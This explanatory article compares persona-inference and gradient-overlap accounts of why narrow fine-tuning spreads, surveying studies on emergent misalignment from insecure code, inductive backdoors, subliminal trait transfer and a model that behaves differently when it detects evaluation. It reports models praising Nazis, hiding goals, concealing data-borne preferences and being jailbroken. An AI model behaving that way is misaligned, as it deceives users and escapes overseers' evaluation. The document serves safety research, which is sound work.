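# How training spreads in language models: inferred context or shared parameters

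## What the question means and how the two answers differ

When developers train a language model further on a narrow set of examples, its behaviour often changes in situations the examples didn't cover. For example, a model trained to insert security holes into code may talk about harming people when someone asks it an ordinary question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. With other training, the new behaviour appears only when the input resembles the training examples.

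Researchers explain the spread in two main ways. On the inferred-context account, training examples serve as evidence about who is speaking. After training, the model responds to other inputs as if it had inferred what kind of person or situation would have produced the examples. On the shared-parameter account, each training step alters numbers inside the model that many other inputs also use, so a change made for one input affects the answers to others.

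### Training, context and persona

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write an answer, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

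The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads, and at each position compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. The loss measures how far off the probabilities were. The developer then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows which way to move each weight, and how strongly, to reduce the loss. The developer adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction and repeats the process until the network predicts well.

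Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants, so a network that predicts such stories well must have some model of the people in them. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that the network learns to write in this way.

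A model fresh from pre-training only continues text. Developers turn it into a chatbot by laying out the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, letting the model write the assistant's part, and adjusting the weights until that part reads the way they want. Here, fine-tuning means any such further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the answers, and each step raises the probability of the supplied text, much as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each step makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The two methods get their text from different sources but update the weights in nearly the same way. The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyses supervised fine-tuning and a reinforcement-learning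 method within one framework, because both work through gradients of the log-probabilities that a model gives to texts.

Context is everything the model reads before it answers: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the message itself and the format. It steers the output without changing the model's weights, and its effect ends when the text is removed. The effect can still be large. Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed this in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by putting harmless biographical facts about Hitler, in question-and-answer form, into the context of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53.

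Without instructions about how to behave, a chat model plays the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to be. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the default persona. Most worries about fine-tuning concern changes to this persona, because it is the one most users talk to.

### The inferred-context account

Suppose a model has read a text $x$ and some continuation $y$ is possible. The text rarely settles who is speaking. On the inferred-context account, the model's prediction is an average over hidden speakers $z$:

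$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $P(z \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to speaker $z$ after reading $x$, and $P(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that this speaker would go on to write $y$. "Speaker" is shorthand, because $z$ can also be a period, a genre or a situation. The formula describes the model's behaviour and does not require the network to contain a list of speakers.

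For the reading of prompts this picture has a fair amount of support. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) builds on a line of research in which a network's predictions come from a posterior, meaning a set of probabilities that the context has revised, and cites evidence that trained networks do maintain and update one. The inferred-context account adds that training has the same kind of effect as reading, except that it lasts. After training on the pair $(x, y)$, each speaker's weight changes in proportion to how well that speaker predicted $y$:

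$$P_{\text{new}}(z) \propto P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Marks and colleagues ask of any training example, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They expect training on that example to make the assistant more like that character.

Suppose a user asks for a short program and the training answer contains a security hole. Three speakers might have written that answer. The result can depend heavily on whether the user asked for insecure code. The table gives each speaker's weight before training, then the result without that request and with it.

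| Hidden speaker | Weight before | Chance of insecure code, unrequested | Weight after | Chance of insecure code, requested | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Malicious coder | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Novice | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

If the user didn't ask for the flaw, the products are 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for the careful assistant, 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0090 for the malicious coder and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0060 for the novice. Dividing each by their total, 0.0248, gives about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. A single example lowers the careful assistant's probability from 0.98 to about 0.40 because a careful assistant almost never writes such code unasked. If the user did ask for the flaw, perhaps for a security class, the careful assistant would usually comply as well, so the code would be weak evidence about who wrote it and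 the probabilities would hardly change.

Consider an unrelated question, such as what the model would do with unlimited power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the malicious coder gives a hostile answer half the time and the other two speakers each do so once in a thousand times. Before training, the model gives hostile answers about 0.6% of the time. After training on the unrequested code, the rate is about 18%. After training on the same code with the request in place, it is still about 0.6%. On this account, training transfers only because the example changes the mix of speakers, which determines the answers to every later question. Inoculation prompting relies on the same reasoning: developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove it afterwards.

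The arithmetic should not be taken too literally. A second unrequested example, treated the same way, would push the probability of the careful assistant below 1%, whereas real fine-tuning proceeds in small steps whose size the developer picks. Marks and colleagues describe the strict version, on which fine-tuning is the same as conditioning on the training examples, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) give one reason for doubt in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Fine-tuned models can fail to reverse a relation they have just learned, or miss a deduction that follows from it, and learning from context shows different biases. If fine-tuning were the same as conditioning, the two should generalise alike. A weaker claim is still plausible, which is that the inference about the speaker gives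 the direction in which behaviour shifts elsewhere, while the speed and size of the shift depend on other things.

### The shared-parameter account

Let $f(x)$ be the log-probability that the model gives to some kind of answer on input $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of $f(x)$: one number per weight, which records how much $f(x)$ rises when that weight rises a little. A training step that raises $f(x)$ moves the weights by $\eta\, g(x)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The network has only one set of weights, so the same movement also affects its output on any other input $x'$. To first order (that is, ignoring terms in the square of the step size), the change there is

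$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\, g(x) \cdot g(x')$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

In an invented network with three weights, the output on the trained input $x$ depends on the first and third weights, with gradient $(1, 0, 1)$, and the output on an untrained input $x'$ depends on the second and third, with gradient $(0, 1, 1)$. With a step size of 0.1, training on $x$ moves the weights by $(0.1, 0, 0.1)$. This raises the output on $x$ by 0.2 and the output on $x'$ by 0.1, half as much, entirely through the third weight. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) derives the general ratio of the change on $x'$ to the change on $x$, which is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the trained input's gradient, or 1/2 in this example.

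This calculation doesn't depend on what the texts mean. The two inputs could be near-identical coding requests, or a coding request and a question about dinner, and the answer would still be one half. If the gradient at $x'$ had been $(0, 1, 0)$, the output there would not have changed, and with $(0, 1, -1)$ it would have fallen by 0.1. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on the internals of models, interprets the sign of the product the same way when both gradients are of the loss. A positive product means that the step also reduces the loss on the untrained example, and a negative one means that it increases it.

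Ren splits the effect of a training step into parts, two of which matter here. The first is how similar the trained input is to the input whose prediction is being measured, as judged by their gradients. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a step on a "4" changes the prediction for a "9" much more than for a "0". The second is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target. If the model already assigns the target answer a high probability, the gap is small and the step changes predictions little, for the trained input or any other.

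The approximation is very good for single steps on small networks. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, took a digit-reading network with 240,000 weights and compared the formula's estimate with the real change in loss at each step on 100 test images, finding a correlation of 0.978. A language model is far larger and takes many steps, and its gradients drift as the weights move. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran experiments on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves as if the gradients were nearly fixed, provided that a prompt recasts the task as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the inner products change in size while a language model trains, but their overall pattern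 stays remarkably stable. Gradients from before training are therefore probably a usable guide to where a change will spread, but a worse guide to how far it will go.

### Why the accounts are not strict rivals

A model can only store a conclusion about the speaker in its weights. If training shifts the model towards the malicious coder, it does so by changing weights that the model also uses to answer the question about unlimited power. Every case that the inferred-context account explains can therefore also be described, at a lower level, as overlapping gradients. But gradients can also overlap for reasons other than a similar speaker, such as a shared format, vocabulary or length.

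Charpiat and colleagues make the connection fairly exact. In a plain network that uses each weight only once, the inner product of two gradients is a sum over the network's activations, the numbers its units compute on the way to an output. A unit adds a lot to the sum when it is strongly active on both inputs and both outputs depend on it. (Language models reuse their weights at every token, which makes the sum messier.) If some unit tracks whether the speaker means harm, a coding request and a question about power would overlap through that unit, and the gradient formula would predict the same spread as the explanation based on the inferred speaker. If the units the two inputs share mostly track the chat format, the change would instead spread to other inputs in that format, whoever seemed to be talking.

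The two accounts disagree about which quantity predicts transfer. A supporter of the inferred-context account reads the training examples, asks who would write them, and predicts transfer from the answer. A supporter of the shared-parameter account needs access to the model itself, to measure which inputs use the same weights and representations. Either account can be made to fit the results afterward, because nearly any result fits some imaginable speaker and any spread can be called overlap of some sort. A result therefore supports an account only if someone specified the speaker, or the measure of overlap, before seeing it.

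### Where the accounts part

One disputed question is what happens when the answers stay the same and only the prompt changes. On the inferred-context account, a request for insecure code should stop the spread, because the request explains why the code is insecure. But a drop in spread would do little to settle which account is right. The request also makes the insecure answer more probable before training starts, which shrinks the gap in Ren's analysis and therefore the update to the weights. An informative experiment would change either what an answer implies about the speaker or how probable the answer is, but not both.

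The two answers also differ on confinement, or why some habits stay in the context where the model learned them while others appear everywhere. Zhao and colleagues measure this as narrowness, the rate of the behaviour in its training context minus its average rate in other contexts, excluding contexts that ask for it. A hypothetical behaviour with a rate of 90% in its training context and 30% elsewhere would have a narrowness of 60 percentage points. If inference about the speaker governs transfer, a habit should stay in its training context when that context explains it, as an instruction to play a villain explains villainous lines. If shared parameters govern transfer, confinement depends on whether the context engages parts of the network that other contexts don't, so a meaningless string of characters might confine a habit as well as a sensible instruction does.

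The accounts also imply different changes inside the model. If fine-tuning changes the model's belief about the speaker, that should appear as a shift in a few representations of character that existed before fine-tuning, and reversing that shift should undo most of the damage. If training spreads through overlapping parameters in general, neither result need follow, because the changes could be scattered across many components with no single character behind them.

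The last question is whether we can predict how far a habit will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports how often five fine-tuned models showed a persona's behaviour inside and outside the training domain. The two rates often fell on a straight line when both were put on a probit scale, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. For an unsafe persona, the line was steeper when training could change only a few early layers than when it could change only a few deep ones. A forecast based only on who wrote the examples would miss that difference, because the choice of layers is unrelated to the writer.

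## The case that models infer who is speaking

The inferred-context account grew out of a view about how language models read. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a network trained only to predict text can come to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote it. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus likened the network to a simulator and attributed the opinions in its output to the characters it simulates, not to the network itself. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues asked how people could safely get useful work from such a predictor by choosing what it is conditioned on. Marks and colleagues cite all three works and do not claim the idea is new. They name it the persona selection model and survey the evidence.

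### What the persona selection model claims

On this view, pre-training teaches a network to produce text as many different characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. One can then predict what a chatbot will do by asking what that character would do.

Marks and colleagues argue that training should work this way because, by the end of pre-training, the network already has machinery for writing people with goals and opinions. Later training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the assistant behaves as a knowledgeable, decent person might. Adjusting the existing machinery to fit those dialogues is much easier than building a new source of behaviour from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes. They also point to slips that developers had no apparent reason to train for, but that a character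 assembled from human writing could be expected to make. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, explained why humans crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, applied the idea to narrow training in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. An assistant who sabotages Python code but is honest and kind about everything else would be a very strange person, and the pre-training text contains hardly anyone like that. Generally malicious characters are much more common in it. In the notation of the previous section, let $b$ be a broad villain, $n$ a narrow one and $D$ the insecure code:

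$$\frac{P(b \mid D)}{P(n \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid b)}{P(D \mid n)} \cdot \frac{P(b)}{P(n)}$$

Both villains would write the code, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the data don't favour either one. If the broad villain was a hundred times as probable as the narrow one before training, it still is afterwards, although both have become more probable relative to the honest assistant. Only examples of good conduct on other topics would shift the odds towards the narrow villain. Evans adds that his team doesn't have a full explanation, since neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorised habits.

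The argument doesn't require fine-tuning to be exactly Bayesian. The strict view that fine-tuning is conditioning, which Marks and colleagues don't fully accept, implies that the network remains a pure text predictor. Some of their own observations count against that. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plain document with no dialogue that began a list of steps for making anthrax, the model always changed the subject, whereas a pure predictor would have continued the list. The assistant's preferences also affect text written in the user's voice, such as the outcome of a coin flip. Other researchers have found a small number of internal features, under 1% in one study, that exist only after post-training. Small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles also appear to gain new abilities.

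These observations don't refute the modest claim, which is only that the assistant's traits largely determine behaviour. In a shorter statement of the idea, Anthropic is confident that it captures an important part of what current assistants do, but less sure how complete it is. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes it as incomplete for present systems as well as future ones. However, the word "largely" makes the modest claim hard to refute, whereas the strong view would at least give numbers to check if anyone could measure the probabilities.

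### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and an assistant supplied code with a security hole. The user never asked for the hole, and the assistant never mentioned it. The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it thought about gender roles. Some answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

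A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment but still made sense. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the team had selected and 6% on 48 it had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how broadly the harm spread. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

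Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same coding requests, and those models did not become broadly misaligned. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison in four families of models, using the original data and the eight questions, with 30 answers to each question. The table gives the models' mean alignment scores, where higher is better.

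| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code did more damage than fine-tuning on secure code in every model family, by 21 to 52 points. But Alibaba's two Qwen models also got worse after secure code. In Qwen3, the decline was about a third as large as after insecure code, so some of the harm to that model may come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

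### The same code, requested for a class

The most important control for the inferred-context account keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching students secure programming. The wording and stated purpose vary across examples. Models trained on these data showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions.

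Both groups of models practised writing the same harmful text, so this result rules out the simplest explanation of emergent misalignment, that such practice makes a model harmful. Betley and colleagues proposed that the class request offers an explanation for the assistant's answer that doesn't involve bad intentions. The worked example in the previous section uses the same reasoning. But the class request also makes the insecure answer more probable before training, so this control can't separate the two accounts.

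Later tests make the result look weaker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the original one, trained GPT-4.1 on the class data seven times. These models were almost never misaligned on the plain questions. But when the researchers wrapped each question in a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate and the answer would contain no intentional errors, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone doesn't cause the misalignment. In GPT-4o, the rate for models trained on the class data was only 0.3%.

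If the request had fully explained the insecure code, GPT-4.1 should have learned nothing bad about the assistant, whether or not a class was mentioned. The model may have inferred a more suspicious character, someone who talks about legitimate purposes while doing harm, but nobody seems to have suggested this before the result was known.

The control failed in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf fine-tuned it on both versions of the data and collected 400 answers from each trained model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the unrequested code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the class version, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf then measured how far the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers, by taking the inner product of that step with the gradient of the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers. With identical code, the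 unrequested version pushed the model further in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was about 7% of the push that the two versions had in common, and a first step on harmless chat pushed the model even further.

So the request does affect what this model learns, but too little to show in its answers. One guess is that larger models are better at working out why someone would want insecure code, which would explain why the control works in GPT-4o but not in this model. Evans told Qureshi that researchers don't understand well how emergent misalignment varies with model size.

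### Evidence that the assistant's character has changed

OpenAI reports that misaligned reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, occasionally refer to taking on a "bad boy persona". The underlying study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training, and linked it to internal features for misaligned characters. In the models without safety training, the spread can't simply be the loss of a safety habit, because they never had one. The remarks about personas are weaker evidence because they are rare and a model's description of its own behaviour needn't match what causes it.

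Costa and Vicente's results fit less well with the idea that training only changes who the assistant is. They told their models to play 100 different people and rate items on a moral questionnaire from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time. It did so 48% of the time after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same item repeatedly as the same person, but their accuracy on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall.

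In the formula for an average over speakers, conditioning changes $P(z \mid x)$, the probability of each speaker, but not $P(y \mid x, z)$, how a given speaker talks. If fine-tuning is conditioning, a model told to play a particular nurse or farmer should therefore do so about as well as before. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play people at all, which they call persona-model collapse. This can occur alongside a change in the assistant's character, so it is a problem mainly for the strong view that fine-tuning is conditioning. The 48% after fine-tuning on secure code suggests that a good part of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general.

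### Harmless data that point to a person or a period

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which reports experiments with no harmful training examples. In one, they trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Marks and colleagues explain this the same way as the insecure code: someone who uses those bird names probably lives in that century, so training on them makes an assistant from that century more probable.

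The bird names are cleaner evidence than the insecure code in one respect. Erosion of safety training, which was added late in training, might explain emergent misalignment. It doesn't explain the error about the number of states, because safety training didn't teach the model how many there are today. Random damage to the model's knowledge would also be unlikely to produce 38, which was the correct number in an earlier period.

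Another experiment in the same paper trained a model on facts about Adolf Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues describe the data as 90 questions with answers that match his biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, plus 3,000 ordinary examples. Evans told Qureshi that the team wanted to know whether misalignment could appear when the training set contained no bad behaviour. The team had kept politics out of the questions, but the trained model still spoke of expanding Germany's territory when asked about political goals.

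A single fact does little to identify the man. But if each fact fits a tenth of all people and the facts are independent, ten of them together fit one person in ten billion. A reader who knows enough biography can therefore identify him from facts that each seem harmless, and a filter that checks each training example separately would find nothing to remove. The team got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones about whom the internet has far less text.

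All 90 questions included an unusual instruction to put the answer between special tags, and the new identity depended on that instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues included it in prompts to GPT-4.1 models trained on these data, 31% of the answers to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler", and 11% of the answers to the standard eight questions were misaligned. Without it, the models still called themselves ChatGPT and behaved normally. The models learned something closer to "the person who answers in this format is Hitler" than to "the assistant is Hitler".

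As the previous section described, Berczi and colleagues got a similar change of identity by placing such facts in the prompt, with no training. The same clues lead to the same character whether a model reads them in a prompt or trains on them, as one would expect if models infer context. The result also fits the shared-parameter account. Old bird names appear in old books alongside other facts about the 1880s, and Hitler's tastes appear in biographies alongside his politics, so a network may well represent them with overlapping parts. These experiments mostly show which kind of overlap matters. A taste in music and a territorial ambition are linked because a particular person had both, and it's hard to see how format or vocabulary could link them.

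### Bad character compared with bad advice

If training spreads because the model infers the speaker's character, then training on text that openly displays a character should spread further than training on text that is merely wrong. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They trained the models on answers to users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance, generated under a system prompt that specified an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. For comparison, they trained the same models on incorrect advice that did not come from such a character.

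The models trained on evil answers scored much higher for misalignment on a range of other prompts than the models trained on incorrect advice, which scored close to zero. On a broad test of general knowledge in school and university subjects, the evil models did about as well as before, while the incorrect-advice models got worse. A model can therefore become misaligned without becoming less capable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that misalignment is corrupted knowledge.

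Evil answers contain open malice, which is very close to what the grader was counting, so these models needed to generalise less and the comparison is not a clean one. A better test would hold the visible content fixed and vary only what it suggests about the writer, as the class control does. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also seems at odds with experiments cited by Costa and Vicente, in which harmful medical, financial and sports advice did cause emergent misalignment. Su and colleagues' strict scoring may explain some of the difference, since they counted an answer only if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or clearly unethical acts. When they trained models on one subject and tested them on another, the evil character appeared more weakly than the sycophantic and hallucinating ones.

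### Learning about the assistant from statements

All the experiments so far trained a model on examples of how someone answers. If training works as evidence about the speaker, a plain description of the speaker should also work.

According to Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model in 2023 on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The training data contained no examples of anyone replying in German, but the model did so when told to respond as Pangolin. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a version of Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

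A crude version of the shared-parameter account, in which behaviour spreads between texts that look alike, doesn't easily explain this result, because an English sentence about Pangolin doesn't look like a German answer to a question about the weather. But the prompt and the training text both contain the name, and training may have tied the network's representation of that name to German. The result shows that the meaning of a training text can determine where its effect appears, but not that the network compared hypotheses about a speaker.

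In 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models on definitions of made-up names, each marked with one of two arbitrary tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and definitions with the other did not. The researchers then trained the models on new definitions, some with each tag. The models were later better at answering questions about the names whose definitions had the reliable tag. This effect, called implicit meta-learning, resembles the way a reader believes a trustworthy source more readily than a doubtful one. However, one explanation the researchers suggested involves only gradients. Earlier training may have aligned the gradients for reliable definitions with the gradients for the questions. If so, the kind of overlap that the rival account describes can lead a network to act like a careful reader.

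What a model reads about AI in general may also affect its behaviour. A chat model learns early in post-training that the assistant is an AI. If the persona selection model is right, the chat model should then draw on what it has read about AIs. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added extra descriptions of AI behaviour to the pre-training text. After post-training, the assistant was worse if those descriptions were of bad behaviour and better if they were of good behaviour.

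In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written documents about bad behaviour did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. The inferred-context account could explain this if models treat a nasty document as evidence about its author and a nasty answer in a dialogue as evidence about the assistant. The shared-parameter account could also explain it, because the question-and-answer pairs share a format with the test questions and the documents don't. This comparison alone isn't enough to tell which account is right.

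### Whether the account could have been wrong

The main objection is that one can find a suitable persona for almost any result. Suppose training on insecure code had changed nothing outside coding. A supporter could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless or inexperienced and mean no harm, so the model had correctly inferred that the writer was a novice.

In the previous section's arithmetic, one unrequested example raised the rate of hostile answers to about 18%. If the careful assistant, the malicious coder and the novice start with probabilities of 0.80, 0.001 and 0.199 instead, and everything else stays the same, the rate rises only from 0.15% to about 0.45%. In a test with 400 answers, that would mean about two hostile ones, and researchers could easily report no effect. Nobody can read the starting probabilities off the network, so the account fits a dramatic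 result and a null result equally well.

Still, the malicious coder becomes more probable in both calculations, because he is more likely than the average speaker to write insecure code. The account therefore predicts the direction of the change even where it doesn't predict the size, and it would count against the account if training on unrequested security holes made models kinder. The training data are also stranger than ordinary careless work, because all 6,000 answers contain a flaw, and even a poor programmer sometimes avoids one by luck.

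Supporters also have latitude in how they treat cases that don't seem to fit their account. Researchers can search for strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model takes such a string as a sign that the assistant is compliant. They attribute the effect to a fault in the underlying network, roughly as if someone had got a story's author drunk. That may well be right, but without an independent way to recognise a fault, supporters could use this explanation to dismiss counterexamples. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that the breadth of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 depends on the fine-tuning method. This is another difficulty for the account, because the method carries no information about who wrote the examples.

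A record of successful predictions would answer the objection better, but there are few of them. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he didn't think anyone had predicted emergent misalignment, and that he knew of no earlier theoretical argument for it. Andreas, janus, and Hubinger and colleagues had all published by then. So the result that did most to make the persona view popular came as a surprise, and researchers used the view to explain it only afterwards. The explanation of the class control was published with the result, and the later finding of harm under class-like prompts counts against the simplest form of that explanation. The Pangolin experiment was more than two years old when Marks and colleagues cited it as support, and they present the finding by Tice and colleagues alongside the prediction it confirms.

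The Hitler experiment has a better claim to have tested a prediction made in advance. By Evans's account, his team was already thinking in terms of the assistant's character when it asked whether harmless facts could produce a harmful model, and it built the data to find out. The experiment could easily have failed. A null result with the bird names would also have been hard to explain away, because few modern writers use those names. Before presenting their results, Su and colleagues said they expected character to spread further than error, though both the prediction and the results appear in the same paper.

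Nadaf tested predictions of the account, with mixed results. If the network can easily move from one character to another, there should be a direction in which its weights can shift while the loss barely rises. Nadaf looked for this flat direction and found none. The loss rose along the persona directions as it does around any ordinary minimum, and about seven times more steeply than along random directions. A test with a planted flat direction showed that the method would have detected one. Nadaf says that only the strongest form of the account makes this prediction, so the result does not count against the more modest claim.

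Nadaf's experiment supported the other prediction of the inferred-context account, that a fixed amount of bad data does more harm when it covers more subjects. Ignorance could explain a person's bad advice in one field, but it is a poor explanation for bad advice in four. There is less reason to expect more harm from wider coverage if broad misalignment is only a by-product of many small weight changes. Spreading the data over four subjects increased broad misalignment by more than Nadaf could attribute to adding the separate effects together or to having more varied data. The evidence comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

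Marks and colleagues also predict that training a model to falsely deny knowing of a system prompt would make the assistant more likely to lie about other things. Developers who want the prompt kept secret could train the model to give this denial or to say that it can't reveal the contents. To test the prediction, researchers could compare the effects of training on each reply. They could match the replies for topic, format and length, and choose wordings to which the model assigns about equal probability before training. The replies would then differ mainly in what they imply about the speaker's honesty.

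## The case that updates spread through shared parameters

In almost every experiment so far, a reader of the training examples could guess something about the writer, such as that they were a saboteur, a Victorian or a particular dictator. Supporters of the shared-parameter account would rather look at examples that don't let anyone guess anything about the writer. If behaviour still spreads after training on those, it can spread without any recognisable clue about who is speaking.

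### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues described such a case in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). The researchers tell a model, called the teacher, in its system prompt that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. In the version that Feng, Springer and colleagues use in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a typical request gives five numbers, beginning 192, 437, 362, and asks for up to ten more of at most three digits each. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining requests and answers, without the system prompt. The student often picks up the teacher's preference, naming owls as its favourite animal and sometimes mentioning them in answers to everyday questions.

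The rates vary with the training method, the model and the animal. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, and the student named cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with one training method and 3% with another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, and a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment.

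*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues also looked for the preference in the data itself, by asking other models to judge the numbers and by putting the numbers into a model's context. Neither method could identify the trait. The facts about Hitler, by contrast, changed the model's identity when it merely read them. Training on the numbers had an effect that reading them did not, which is some evidence against the view that training works like reading but lasts longer.

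Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, whose pre-training had started from different random weights. This suggested that the mechanism depends on the weights.

### Why copying numbers can copy a preference

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this mechanism, assuming that teacher and student start from the same weights and that each takes one small step. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate the core of the theorem in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

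Suppose the teacher takes a step that reduces some loss $L_T$, which might measure how rarely it names owls. The step changes its weights by $\Delta_T = -\eta_T \nabla L_T$, where $\eta_T$ is the step size. The student will copy other outputs, such as the probabilities of numbers. Let $J$ be the table of gradients of those outputs, one row per output. To first order, the teacher's step changes them by $J\Delta_T$. A student that tries to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's will therefore take a first step of

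$$\Delta_S = \eta_S\, J^\top J \Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two steps is $\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta_S \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2$. A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher. Since $\Delta_T$ points in the direction that reduces $L_T$, the student's step reduces $L_T$ too, or at worst leaves it unchanged:

$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta_S}{\eta_T} \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \le 0$$

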